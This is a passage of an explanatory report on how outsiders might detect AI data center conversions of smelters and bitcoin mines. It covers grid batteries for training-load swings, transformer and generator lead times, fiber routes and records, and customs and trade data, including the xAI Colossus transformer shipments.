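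Grid rules may raise the number again. A 2025 Texas law requires new or expanded sites that draw 75 MW or more to be ready to cut their load or switch to their own generators in an emergency. Grid operators want sites to switch only on request, because an unplanned switch can disrupt the grid. In July 2026, a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia caused data centers to disconnect more than 3,000 MW of load, which Mughees and colleagues call the largest such event on record. Voltage rose across the region until operators restored normal conditions.

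AI training creates a different need for batteries, because the chips working on a training run all pause at once while they exchange results or save their progress. Site power can fall from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds and recover just as fast. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) includes measurements of chip power rising and falling about once every 20 seconds.

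A rough worst case for the hypothetical site is a single job that uses every server and swings between 100 MW and 25 MW, spending ten seconds at each level. The average is 62.5 MW. To show the grid a flat load, a battery would have to supply 37.5 MW for ten seconds, then absorb 37.5 MW for the next ten:

energy per swing = 37.5 MW × 10 seconds ≈ 0.1 MWh

The UPS already holds about 80 times that much energy, but it would have to charge and discharge more than 4,300 times a day. *EasyRider* (2026) notes that conventional UPS systems are not designed to smooth swings that last seconds, and *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) warns that such frequent cycling can wear batteries out faster.

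One proposal is to pair a large battery with supercapacitors at the site's grid connection. Supercapacitors store little energy but tolerate very frequent cycling. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also lists alternatives that need no separate battery yard, including software changes, power smoothing on the chips and storage inside the racks. An operator running several jobs can stagger them so that their power peaks do not coincide, which requires no new storage. According to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), controlling the large batteries is still an open problem.

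A large battery beside a server hall is a mild sign of AI training, because servers training AI raise and lower their power use together and ordinary web servers don't. But utilities and solar farms buy the same battery containers, and an AI site may operate without them.

### Lead times in 2025 and 2026

The most widely quoted lead times (the time between ordering equipment and receiving it) come from *Making the connection* (2025), by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie. In the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 for generator step-up units and 44 for switchgear. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* gives the step-up figure as 144. Step-up units raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage, so a data center needs them only if it builds its own plant.

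Power transformers took about 50 weeks to arrive in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. By mid-2025 the wait had begun to ease, falling ten weeks in a single quarter. But in the same quarter, the average wait for three-phase pad-mounted transformers, building transformers that typically stand on a concrete slab beside a hall, rose from 30 to 46 weeks.

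In April 2026, Wood Mackenzie put lead times for critical data center components at 18 to 36 months, according to *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026). That is 78 to 156 weeks, so the old average of 128 weeks could still be about right. *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (Rystad Energy, 2026), published in May, gives lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. In November, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) put typical transformer waits at more than two years.

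Some estimates are much higher. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine say high-capacity transformers can take four years. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports three to five years for the biggest units. It also gives a current average of 128 weeks, the same as the 2025 figure, so it is probably a repeat rather than a new measurement.

A 75 MVA transformer is much smaller than the largest that utilities buy. A new order placed in late 2026 would probably take one to two and a half years to arrive.

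Estimates for switchgear also conflict. Linesight reports that most of the more standard electrical equipment in the Americas, including switchgear and UPS units, now takes between the low 30s and 40 weeks to arrive. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says that medium-voltage switchgear can take up to 80 weeks and transformers up to 50. McKinsey's figures are maximums, which explains some of the gap in switchgear. Its transformer figure probably refers to transformers for buildings, since 50 weeks would be quick for a power transformer.

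| Equipment | Quantity for 100 MW of IT power | Average, second quarter of 2025 | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, 75 MVA | 3, including a spare | 128 weeks | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest (Rystad Energy) |
| Building transformers, 2.5 MVA | 55 to 110 | 46 weeks | Up to 50 weeks (McKinsey) |
| Switchgear | Depends on the number of paths | 44 weeks | Low 30s to 40 weeks (Linesight); up to 80 weeks (McKinsey) |
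| UPS | At least 100 MW | No figure | Low 30s to 40 weeks (Linesight) |
| Generators, 2.8 MW | 8 to 47 | No figure | 100 to 105 weeks (Linesight) |

Large generators may now take longer to arrive than power transformers. In 2024, they took 60 to 70 weeks in the Americas. Buyers in the Asia-Pacific region and the Gulf wait 85 to 90 weeks. Buyers in all these regions depend on much the same few manufacturers.

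The leading makers quote delivery times of up to 107 weeks, but Koppelman and colleagues found an apparent exception. An executive at Generac, an American company better known for household generators, said it delivers certain models in about 30 weeks. That figure comes from Generac itself, and the article's publisher is affiliated with an investment fund that was betting on Generac's shares. Still, a newcomer with spare factory space could plausibly deliver faster than companies with full order books.

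Small generators arrive much sooner. Global Power Supply's *Generator Lead Times in 2026*, a dealer's guide, lists 12 to 30 weeks for units of 500 to 600 kW. But full backup for the hypothetical site would require about 217 of the 600 kW units, each with its own engine to maintain.

Delivery times for smoothing batteries are harder to estimate. The batteries need their own transformers and switchgear, so a developer probably couldn't connect them much faster than the rest of the electrical system.

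### Why an average says little about one project

Wood Mackenzie groups its lead times by transformer type, not by voltage or size. Its "power transformer" category can include both a 75 MVA unit and one several times larger, even though the larger unit takes longer to build and fewer factories can make it.

Quoted lead times also start from different points. Patrick Tarver, a broker who told POWER that "there is not a shortage", offered to deliver a substation transformer in 12 to 14 months, counted from the day the buyer approves the engineering drawings. Wood Mackenzie counts from receipt of the order, before the drawings are complete. Tarver earns a markup of 12–15% on each sale, and POWER could not confirm how widely his claim holds.

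Tarver's argument about procurement is more convincing. Utilities buy from approved lists of manufacturers, and Tarver thinks this makes them wait for familiar manufacturers while other factories have spare capacity. A private developer that owns its substation can choose from more manufacturers, as long as the utility accepts the equipment. Part of the measured wait could therefore come from the buyers' own rules, which a bitcoin company converting a mine doesn't necessarily have to follow.

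Large buyers often avoid the queue by paying to reserve a factory's production slots. Michael Novev of the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell says some now pay a premium to do this before choosing a site, pv magazine reports. The company can give a reserved slot to whichever project is ready first, so the transformer seems to arrive quickly at that site even though the company paid for the slot long before. Counting back 128 weeks from a delivery is therefore not a reliable way to date the start of a conversion.

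Money can also change a buyer's place in the queue. Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher says manufacturers have gone back to customers with year-old orders and asked for 20% more to keep the delivery date, according to the American Public Power Association. The largest technology companies pay because a late opening would cost them more. As a result, smaller buyers may wait longer than average.

Stockpiling also distorts the lead-time figures. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* describes how American utilities hoarded pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023 and then needed fewer new ones, so the lead time fell. Hoarding works less well for large units because each utility orders to its own specifications, and a spare built for one substation may not fit another (Gordon 2026, *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*). Some buyers refurbish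 old transformers while they wait for new ones. Closed smelters and mills are an obvious place to look for old units.

Gordon thinks the shortage will likely last through 2030, even though manufacturers are adding capacity. Production depends on skilled manual work and on a special core steel that only one American company makes. Imports, which supplied an estimated 80% of US power transformers in 2025, face tariffs. In a Johns Hopkins University study that Tuddenham describes, the outlook depends on electricity demand. If demand stays high, the study projects that the United States will fall almost 15% short of the transformers it needs over the next four years. If demand grows modestly, it projects that transformer supply will hold, but other grid equipment will still run short.

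TeraWulf plans to start opening its Hawesville data center in 2027, but average delivery times are not enough to tell whether it can. At the 2025 averages, switchgear ordered when the company bought the smelter in February 2026 would arrive that December, but power transformers would not arrive until the summer of 2028. By Linesight's figures, large generators would arrive in early 2028. Opening in 2027 is feasible if TeraWulf keeps the smelter's transformers, reserved new ones before the purchase, or finds a faster supplier. If it keeps the old ones, outsiders will find no transformer order, however large the data center becomes.

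## What fiber connections does the site need, and who records them?

An AI data center needs optical fiber (strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light), usually in more than one cable, while a smelter can run with little more than an office internet line. How much data has to leave the site depends on what the servers do, but for most uses it is less than you would expect from the size of the buildings.

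### How much data each use sends outside

Network engineers measure bandwidth in gigabits per second (Gbit/s) or terabits per second (Tbit/s, a thousand times as much). A byte is eight bits.

Bitcoin mining needs very little bandwidth. Each machine receives a short description of the next block of transactions, repeats its calculation locally and occasionally sends back a result. D-Central, which sells mining hardware, puts the traffic at 10 to 50 megabytes per machine per day. A 100 MW mine with 3.5 kW machines would have about 28,600 machines and average 0.03 to 0.13 Gbit/s in total, which a good household connection could carry. ServeTheHome measured about 1,000 machines mining other cryptocurrencies and found that 0.01 Gbit/s was enough for all of them. At that ratio, the 100 MW mine would need about 0.3 Gbit/s.

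Training at a single site also needs relatively little outside fiber capacity, because the chips exchange their results inside the building. The outside connection carries training data in and saved copies of the model out. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* At four bytes per token, that is 120 terabytes, which a 10 Gbit/s line could deliver in 27 hours. Images and video would take much longer.

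The saved copies, called checkpoints, are large because they include the training program's working numbers as well as the model. A 10-terabyte checkpoint, enough for a model of roughly 800 billion parameters, contains 80,000 gigabits:

transfer time = 80,000 gigabits ÷ line speed in Gbit/s

Sending one checkpoint takes 22 hours at 1 Gbit/s, 13 minutes at 100 Gbit/s and 80 seconds at 1,000 Gbit/s. Real transfers take somewhat longer because addressing and error checks use part of the line's capacity. One checkpoint a day would occupy a 1 Gbit/s line almost continuously, while a 100 Gbit/s line could carry one every hour with more than three quarters of its capacity free.

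Training one model across several sites can require a lot of fiber capacity between them. In the standard method, every site holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After each step, the sites average their proposed changes to the model. Epoch AI works through an extreme case in which 23 sites train a 72-trillion-parameter model with steps of about five seconds. Each link would have to carry 6,000 Tbit/s, 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable.

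Newer methods let each site train alone for a while and exchange changes less often. Google researchers simulated both approaches for a 5-billion-parameter model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The standard method needed 9.5 to 391 Gbit/s, depending on the number of sites, the length of a training step and how much waiting the operator would accept. The researchers' method needed 0.03 to 3.8 Gbit/s. They also used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model on groups of chips spread across four regions of the United States, without reserving extra bandwidth. Training ran about as fast as in one data center, while the standard method was more than ten times slower.

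Answering users with text takes little bandwidth. If the hypothetical site's 50,000 or so chips each produced 1,000 tokens a second, the raw text would come to 1.6 Gbit/s. The software adds addressing and formatting to each fragment, which could raise this to tens of gigabits per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a group of chips needs about 85 kilobytes per second to answer users and 13.1 megabytes per second to take part in distributed training. Distance hardly matters to users, because light in fiber covers 2,000 km in about 10 milliseconds.

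| Use of a 100 MW site | Approximate outside bandwidth | Main traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | 0.03–0.3 Gbit/s | Block descriptions and results |
| Training at one site | 10–100 Gbit/s | Training data and checkpoints |
| Training over several sites, occasional exchange | 6–760 Gbit/s | Changes to the model |
| Training over several sites, exchange at every step | 2,000–80,000 Gbit/s | Changes to the model |
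| Answering users in text | 2 Gbit/s to several tens | Questions and answers |

The figures in the two multi-site rows come from scaling Google's simulation up to a trillion-parameter model, assuming bandwidth grows in proportion to model size. Epoch AI's example, scaled down in the same way, gives 83,000 Gbit/s, close to the top of the range.

### The network inside the buildings

The densest part of the network is entirely within the site. Epoch AI counts 72 ports of 400 Gbit/s on each rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or 28.8 Tbit/s per rack. With the same ports, the hypothetical site's 700 racks would have a combined capacity of about 20,000 Tbit/s, about 200,000 times that of a 100 Gbit/s outside line.

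This internal network would be good evidence of AI computing, because ordinary servers exchange much less data with one another. But it runs in trays inside the building, and no carrier or highway department has to approve it. Outsiders might learn of the purchase from shipping records for cable and optical parts. The fiber routes that reach the site are easier to find, but they are much less specific to AI computing.

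### Why operators want several routes

An excavator can cut a buried cable, and a repair crew may need hours to reach the break. Suppose each of two routes is out of service 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the failures are independent, both routes are down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But if the two cables share a trench or a bridge, one accident can cut both. Buying service from two carriers doesn't guarantee separate routes, because the carriers may lease strands in the same cable.

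KT, a South Korean carrier, uses two paths for its lines between AI data centers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT's 800 Gbps "AI-Dedicated Lines" for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. BIG Fiber, an American fiber builder, designs for three or four paths, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big Fiber's $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026).

Training alone may not justify a second fiber route. Engineers design long-haul links to work 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. In simulations reported in *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), a training run spread over four sites could miss 2% of its exchanges with little or no measurable harm. The test model had only 22,000 parameters, so this is at best weak evidence about large models. Operators have a stronger reason to buy a second route if they serve paying users or want to be able to switch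 between that and training.

A second route also costs little compared with building the data center. Epoch AI puts underground installation at about $53,000 per kilometer and data center construction at about $12 million per megawatt. Two 50 km routes would therefore cost roughly half a percent of the construction cost of the 100 MW site, excluding chips.

### What an industrial site already has

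Utilities often run fiber inside the ground wire at the top of a transmission line and use it to control breakers at either end. A smelter or mill may therefore have fiber at its substation, but the strands belong to the utility and the developer has to lease them. Many plants also have a rail spur, and long-haul fiber often follows railroads, so a major cable might pass close to such a site without connecting to it.

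Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* warns that a site can be "power-rich while remaining connectivity-thin". Lake Mariner seems better connected, since Converge Digest lists low-latency fiber among its features.

A converted bitcoin mine may already have fiber that was installed for mining. Core Scientific opened a mine in Denton, Texas, and found during testing that the network link it had installed was too slow, according to Voice of Denton's *New bitcoin mining facility requests additional city support*. The company asked the city for help, since the city leases out its unused fiber. The City of Denton's (2022) council agenda for March 22 lists a "Dark Fiber agreement" with Core Scientific. Dark fiber is cable without transmission equipment, so the tenant attaches its own and decides how much data to send.

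According to Epoch AI, Core Scientific began converting the Denton buildings for AI in November 2024. The fiber agreement had come before the council more than two and a half years earlier, so a search for fiber records from the time of the conversion would miss it. Anyone who found the agreement in 2022 would have learned that the site was a bitcoin mine, which it was at the time.

### Building a new route

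The public usually first learns of a long fiber route from the carrier, which wants customers and investors to know about it. *Zayo & Nvidia boost US fibre for AI infrastructure* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the carrier Zayo and NVIDIA announced more than 8,000 miles of new fiber in August 2026, including six new long-haul routes. Digging can start long after the announcement. Telecompaper's *Zayo extends long-term fibre-optic cable supply contract with Corning* quotes Zayo's chief networks officer as saying that long-haul construction takes "years of planning, permitting and materials".

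The builder then needs the right to use a continuous strip of land. It can apply for space beside a public highway, where long routes usually go, or buy easements, which are permanent rights to use part of someone else's property. A company that already controls a corridor can save the builder much of this work. *1,200-mile fiber corridor to connect 4 major Midwest cities* (Randall, 2026) describes a project based on exclusive rights held by Hawkeye Land Co., with construction due to start in spring 2027.

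| Step | Record it may leave | What the record usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Carrier's announcement, sometimes with a map | The customer's name and the exact path |
| Easement over private land | Deed in the county land records | The purpose beyond "communications" |
| Route along or under a road | Right-of-way permit from the state, county or city | The customer and the bandwidth |
| Rail crossing | License from the railroad | Often everything, because the license is a private contract |
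| Cable on existing poles | Application to the pole's owner | Often everything, unless a public utility owns the poles |
| Amplifier buildings | Local building and electrical permits | Any link to a particular data center |

Some routes involve only a few of these steps. Builders for AI customers often avoid poles. For example, ISE Magazine's *New 500-Mile Dark Fiber Route to Link Data Centers* describes a company that buries its whole network. Only long routes need amplifier buildings, because the light must be boosted about every 80 km (50 miles). Zayo's 622-mile route from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, has 13 of them, an average of 44 miles apart.

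Even a city's online records may contain little detail. The online entry for the City of Goodyear, Arizona's *License (Fiber) Agreement* (2026) lists the carrier and the dates (January 2020 to November 2030) but no customer. If a license like this covers the whole city, the carrier could connect a new data center without signing another license, although it might still need a permit to dig up a particular street.

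### The routes into Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is an example of fiber going to a remote AI site, although it is new construction, not a conversion. On October 28, 2025, the carrier FiberLight (2025) announced about 1,000 new route miles in Texas. In February 2026 it added $350 million to an initial commitment of $150 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FiberLight Invests $500M in West Texas AI, Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). The second plan covers 1,400 new route miles across West Texas and includes a third separate route into Abilene.

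FiberLight also says the February plan will add 1.2 million fiber miles. Route miles measure the length of trench or pole line, while fiber miles count every strand in the cable separately. Dividing fiber miles by route miles gives an average of about 860 strands, far more than small towns need for home broadband. The fiber-mile total is the most informative number in the announcement, and a road permit would probably not include it.

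FiberLight's description of the third route names the city but no customer. Converge Digest draws a more direct connection to AI by listing the Stargate Project among FiberLight's earlier Texas builds. But the October expansion also serves regional carriers and public institutions, so even here some of the digging is unrelated to AI. The third route was also a late sign of the Abilene data center complex, because photographers had pictures of the complex five months before FiberLight announced the route.

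### How well fiber identifies AI

The Fiber Broadband Association projects that the United States will need 214 million more fiber miles by 2029. Compute Law Blog reports that 66 million of these, a little under a third, would connect new AI campuses to the main network. The association represents fiber companies, so it has an interest in a high forecast.

Broadband projects leave the same kinds of records. San Antonio's council approved a license for Google Fiber, a home internet provider, to use city rights-of-way (City of San Antonio, 2017). A City of Fort Worth broadband agreement covers a fiber ring for underserved neighborhoods and gives the city 24 dark strands. Mobile carriers need fiber to their towers and apply for the same road permits. In October 2025, Denton's council considered another dark fiber agreement, an exchange with the county government (City of Denton, 2025).

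The number of strands in a cable is only a rough guide to how much traffic it carries. According to Epoch AI, one pair of strands can carry 51 Tbit/s with current equipment, although less over long distances. A single pair could therefore serve almost every use in the bandwidth table, and a 24-strand cable could serve all of them. Builders install hundreds of strands because digging costs about eight times as much as the cable, so a high count may reflect the customers they hope to gain more than present traffic.

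A new fiber cable that ends at a closed smelter, with no town or cell tower beyond it, is fairly good evidence that someone plans a data center there. Two cables that enter from opposite sides are better evidence, since a second cable is seldom worth the cost for a bitcoin mine. Neither shows whether the servers will run AI or ordinary cloud services.

The absence of new fiber construction is only weak evidence that a site is not for AI, because an operator can lease or buy existing strands. Microsoft has linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 "new fiber miles" in a year, but *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company had acquired some of the network's cables years earlier and repurposed them. Even if all the fiber were new, 120,000 fiber miles would fill only about 140 miles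 of trench at the strand count FiberLight is using in Texas.

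## Which of these purchases appear in trade data?

Trade data cover goods that cross a border, including much of the equipment for an American conversion. Governments publish monthly totals, but these are too large to identify one site's purchases. Records of single shipments can identify them if the cargo came by sea and someone can connect the receiver's name to the site.

### National totals and bills of lading

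National trade statistics are monthly totals of the goods entering and leaving a country. Customs offices sort the goods by HS code, the international customs number for a type of product. The first six digits mean the same thing almost everywhere, and each country can add more for finer categories. The tables give value, quantity and country of origin but no company names. US figures for transformers also include weight, which the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States* (2026) defines as the total weight on the nameplate, including the cooling equipment and its oil.

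A bill of lading is the shipping document for one cargo, and it names the goods, the sender and usually the receiver. US customs releases this kind of data for ships arriving from abroad, and analysts can get it within weeks. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, lists 22 items for each shipment, including the names and addresses of the sender and receiver, the port, the weight, the number of pieces and a description of the goods. Companies such as Datamyne, Panjiva and ImportGenius sell searchable versions of the data.

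The 22 items include neither an HS code nor a value, so an analyst can match a shipment to the monthly totals only roughly, by date, port and weight. Some senders do write a code into the description. Mabee's *Database of Chinese-Manufactured Transformers and Equipment in the U.S. Energy Sector* reproduces a description that reads "transformers and accessories 568 cbm hs code: 85042311". The first six digits are the code for large liquid-filled transformers. The last two must come from another country's tariff, because the American subheading is 8504.23.00.

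### What else each code covers

The World Customs Organization, which maintains the codes, classifies liquid-filled transformers by capacity. In WCO Trade Tools' *Système harmonisé*, code 8504.23 covers those above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes (10 MVA), including the hypothetical site's 75 MVA power transformers. The site's 2.5 MVA building transformers fall under 8504.22 if they are liquid-filled.

Cooling equipment is harder to classify. Heading 8415 covers air conditioners that change the temperature and humidity of air, and 8418 covers refrigerators, freezers and other refrigerating machines, according to Logpose's *Nuclear Reactors, Boilers, Machinery and Mechanical Appliances; Parts Thereof*, a copy of the US tariff. A machine that chills water usually belongs in 8418, and a packaged unit that blows cold air into a server hall belongs in 8415. Coolant distribution units, the cooling machines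 most specific to AI, have no separate code. An importer might declare one as a heat exchanger, a pump or a refrigerating machine, depending on its components.

| Equipment | HS code | What else the code covers | Usefulness for finding a conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 8504.23 | Transformers for utilities, wind and solar farms, smelters and mills | Good in a single shipment record, poor in totals |
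| High-voltage switchgear | 8535, 8537.20 | Fuses, surge arresters and control panels above 1,000 volts | Poor, because most large electricity users buy it |
| Chillers and air handlers | Within 8418 and 8415 | Freezers, heat pumps, window units, car air conditioning | Poor, unless the description gives a model |
| Heat exchangers | 8419.50 | Equipment for refineries, breweries and ships | Poor |
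| Large diesel generators | 8502.13 | Backup for hospitals, power for mines and remote towns | Fair if dozens go to one receiver |
| Fiber cable | 8544.70 | Broadband and telephone networks | Very poor |
| Servers | 8471 | Laptops, desktop computers, disk drives | Very good if the description gives a model, poor in totals |

National tariff subdivisions make these purchases slightly easier to identify. The generator code starts at 375 kVA, and the US tariff splits it again at 1,000 kVA. A 2.8 MW generator falls in the upper group, along with every other generator of more than about 800 kW. The Philippines gives cooling towers their own line under 8419.50, according to Treayo's *Heat exchange units*, but that line covers only towers imported into the Philippines.

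The transformer code is an especially weak sign of a data center conversion at industrial sites, because the US government's definition of large power transformers in trade cases includes the rectifier transformers that smelters use. A new transformer shipped to a closed smelter could therefore mean that the owner is restarting the potlines rather than converting the site to a data center. The description on the bill of lading might show which it is if it gives the voltages.

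Published totals often combine several trade codes, which makes them less informative than they look. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for tariffs, puts US imports of transformers at $35.4 billion in 2025. That figure is the total for heading 8504, which also covers rectifiers and other power converters, including laptop chargers.

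Unit counts can mislead in a similar way. The average transformer exported from China in 2025 cost $28,200 (Pan, 2026, *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom*). Dividing the total export value by that price gives about 315,000 units, nearly all of them far too small for a substation.

### One site against a year of imports

Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* estimated that imports would meet 80% of US power transformer supply in 2025 and 50% of distribution transformer supply. The smaller transformers beside a server hall are mostly distribution transformers. If the hypothetical site buys like the rest of the country, its power transformers have about a four in five chance of being imported, and the smaller ones have an even chance.

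The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Large Power Transformers from South Korea* (2024) has unusually good figures for the large units, because the commission surveyed the importers themselves. In 2023, imported transformers of 60 MVA or more had a combined capacity of 124,483 MVA and a value of $1.34 billion. The site needs three units of 75 MVA each, including a spare:

225 MVA ÷ 124,483 MVA ≈ 0.18%

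The year's imports would have supplied about 550 such sites. If one site's three transformers all arrived in the same month, they would make up about 2% of an average month's imported capacity, well within normal variation. Imports rose by 24,180 MVA between 2021 and 2022, as much as 107 sites would buy. The following year they rose by only 223 MVA, almost exactly what one site would buy, but that figure is the net of all increases and decreases across the market.

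The share is probably smaller now. The US market for power transformers above 10 MVA has grown by nearly 300% since 2020, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*.

Servers make up a larger share of imports because they cost much more. A Chinese company sold 308 servers containing NVIDIA chips for $92 million, or about $300,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. At that price and eight chips per server, servers for the site's roughly 50,000 chips would cost about $1.9 billion. The coalition puts 2025 imports of "servers and GPU clusters" at $253 billion, a figure that seems to cover all of heading 8471, including laptops. The site's servers would account for about 0.7% of that year's imports, or 9% of an average month's if they all arrived in the same month. A jump of that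 size might be noticeable, but a large order of office computers could also cause it.

Totals are better at showing the growth of the whole industry. Panjiva's *Supply Chain Edge* found surging shipments of cooling systems, transformers and servers for AI data centers. Totals can also reveal individual purchases when few units are traded. In a small country that imports two or three large transformers in a normal year, three more would stand out. The same is true of a line with few imports in the US tables, which show imports by customs district and country of origin. An analyst who found such a line would know the month, the value and the weight, but would still have to find out who bought the transformers and where they went.

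### Tracing transformers to Colossus

The clearest published case involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, since renamed SpaceXAI. In 2024, the company converted a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis into its first Colossus data center, installing 100,000 NVIDIA chips in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai.

In late 2025, Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* reported, based on customs records from Datamyne, that CTC Property LLC had received at least eight shipments of transformers from China since October 2024. The shipments totaled 2,218 metric tons and came in 1,069 packages. The bills of lading described three-phase transformers filled with mineral oil, some above 10,000 kVA and others between 650 and 10,000 kVA.

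To connect the shipments to xAI, the reporters had to know that CTC Property, a name most people would not recognize, is an xAI affiliate that manages the Tennessee data center. Local records can supply that link, since a county construction permit that Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited in a letter to Musk is also in CTC Property's name. When The Daily Beast asked xAI about the shipments for *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate*, the company replied only, "Legacy Media Lies."

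The site's size is harder to infer from the records. The two capacity ranges exactly match those of codes 8504.22 and 8504.23, so the sender may have copied the customs wording instead of giving the real ratings. A typical 75 MVA transformer weighs about 100 metric tons, by the trade commission's figures, so the recorded 2,218 tons would equal about 22 of them. But the packages average only two tons, which suggests many smaller transformers, large ones shipped in pieces, or both, and each possibility implies a different amount of power.

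It's also unclear which building received the transformers. Colossus 1 had started up by the time the first shipment in the series arrived, and xAI was soon building Colossus 2 in the same city. The reporters also began with a famous data center and looked for its supplier, so the case is only modest evidence that someone could use shipments to find an unknown site.

Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher says that American utilities have largely avoided Chinese transformers, while data centers have bought them to shorten the wait. A very large Chinese transformer arriving in 2025 was therefore evidence of a data center, but only weak evidence, because Mabee's list shows that wind and solar farms bought Chinese units too. It may now be less useful, because Executive Order 14420 bans imports of equipment for the high-voltage grid from China and some other countries. When Wood Mackenzie wrote about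 the order, it was not yet clear how the ban would apply to data centers.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Southeast Asian shipment data to identify 50 shipments of NVIDIA chips that US export rules bar from China. The chips passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is slightly less than the price of one of the $300,000 servers. C4ADS also needed corporate records and Chinese government purchasing records, and it traced the chips to companies and universities, not to particular data centers. It counted only chips that a document names explicitly, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume.

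### Purchases without a usable record

Domestic purchases leave no import record. According to Oligarch Watch, xAI also ordered transformers from Hyosung HICO, a South Korean manufacturer that does part of its production in the United States. *Elon Musk-founded xAI could purchase large order of transformers* (Surrett, 2025) had covered the possible order that May. Any of these transformers made in the United States would be missing from customs data, and nobody could calculate their number from the recorded imports.

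Second-hand equipment may not cross a border either. Crusoe, the Abilene developer, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants, the coalition reports.

In practice, the public gets records only for goods that arrive by sea, which leaves a large gap for land and air cargo. The disclosure law in the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* mentions aircraft as well as ships, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance electronic information for air, truck, and rail cargo* (2012) generally exempts that information from disclosure. The biggest suppliers of high-power transformers for AI data centers are Canada, Mexico and South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, and Canada and Mexico can deliver by road or rail. Mexico also supplies 40% of imports under the main switchgear heading and Canada another 9%, by the coalition's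 figures.

Servers are also among the purchases least likely to have a public bill of lading, although they would be the best evidence of AI. Mexico supplied 36% of 2025 imports by value in the computer category, and Taiwan 34%. Servers from Mexico usually come by truck, and expensive ones from Taiwan often come by air. Chinese transformers are much weaker evidence of AI, but they almost always come by ship, which partly explains why the best-known American case is about them.

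Even for a sea shipment, the listed receiver may not be the site's owner. In three of Mabee's examples, the receiver is M.A. Mortenson, a construction contractor. Mabee matched two of these shipments, whose descriptions gave voltages and capacities, to a wind farm and a solar farm in Texas. The third had the vague description containing the HS code, and Mabee lists its end user as "Indeterminate". Distributors also make the end user hard to identify, because they may import equipment for stock and sell it months later.

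US rules let an importer keep its own name and its suppliers' names from the public for two years at a time. The goods, weight and port can remain visible, so an analyst might know that a 100-ton transformer had landed in Houston, for example, but not who had bought it.

The chances of tracing a purchase by name shrink quickly when these gaps combine. Suppose that 80% of power transformers are imports, two thirds of those come by sea, three quarters of the sea records show the receiver, and half of those receivers are the owner or a known affiliate. Only the 80% is an industry estimate. The other shares are guesses. Then:

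0.80 × 0.67 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 0.20

Trade records would identify the buyer at about one site in five. An analyst who knew enough about contractors and affiliates to connect every receiver to a site would identify the buyer at two in five.

Trade records outside the United States vary widely. ImportGenius' *Search global import and export records* advertises customs data from more than 25 countries, so well over a hundred are not covered. European governments mostly publish totals. Rystad Energy finds that non-European suppliers provide 42% of Europe's power transformer imports, so more than half come from elsewhere in Europe. Goods that move between members of the European Union need no customs declaration, so a German mill's purchase of an Austrian transformer would only add a small amount to the totals in a statistical survey.

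When an importing country publishes little trade data, the exporting country's statistics can fill some of the gaps. If China reports selling ten large transformers to a country, that country probably received them. This method is less reliable when goods pass through a third country. Between 2020 and 2025, Chinese exports of transformers to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion and US imports of transformers from Vietnam grew by $1.4 billion. This could be a sign that Chinese goods are being relabeled, as the coalition believes, but Vietnamese factories that assemble power supplies from Chinese parts would produce similar totals.

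### What suppliers disclose

The seller of a transformer or chiller usually knows where it will be installed, because engineers have to set it up and service it under warranty. Manufacturers disclose some of these locations in press releases, earnings calls and descriptions of past projects. These disclosures can include domestic sales and deliveries through contractors, which can't be traced through customs data. Buyers sometimes publicize orders too, as xAI did with its purchase from Hyosung HICO.

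Suppliers choose what to announce, though. They like to mention famous customers and large orders, and many contracts forbid naming the buyer. An announced order may also shrink or move to another site before delivery. A disclosure is therefore good evidence that a company is buying equipment, but weaker evidence of what is installed at a particular site.

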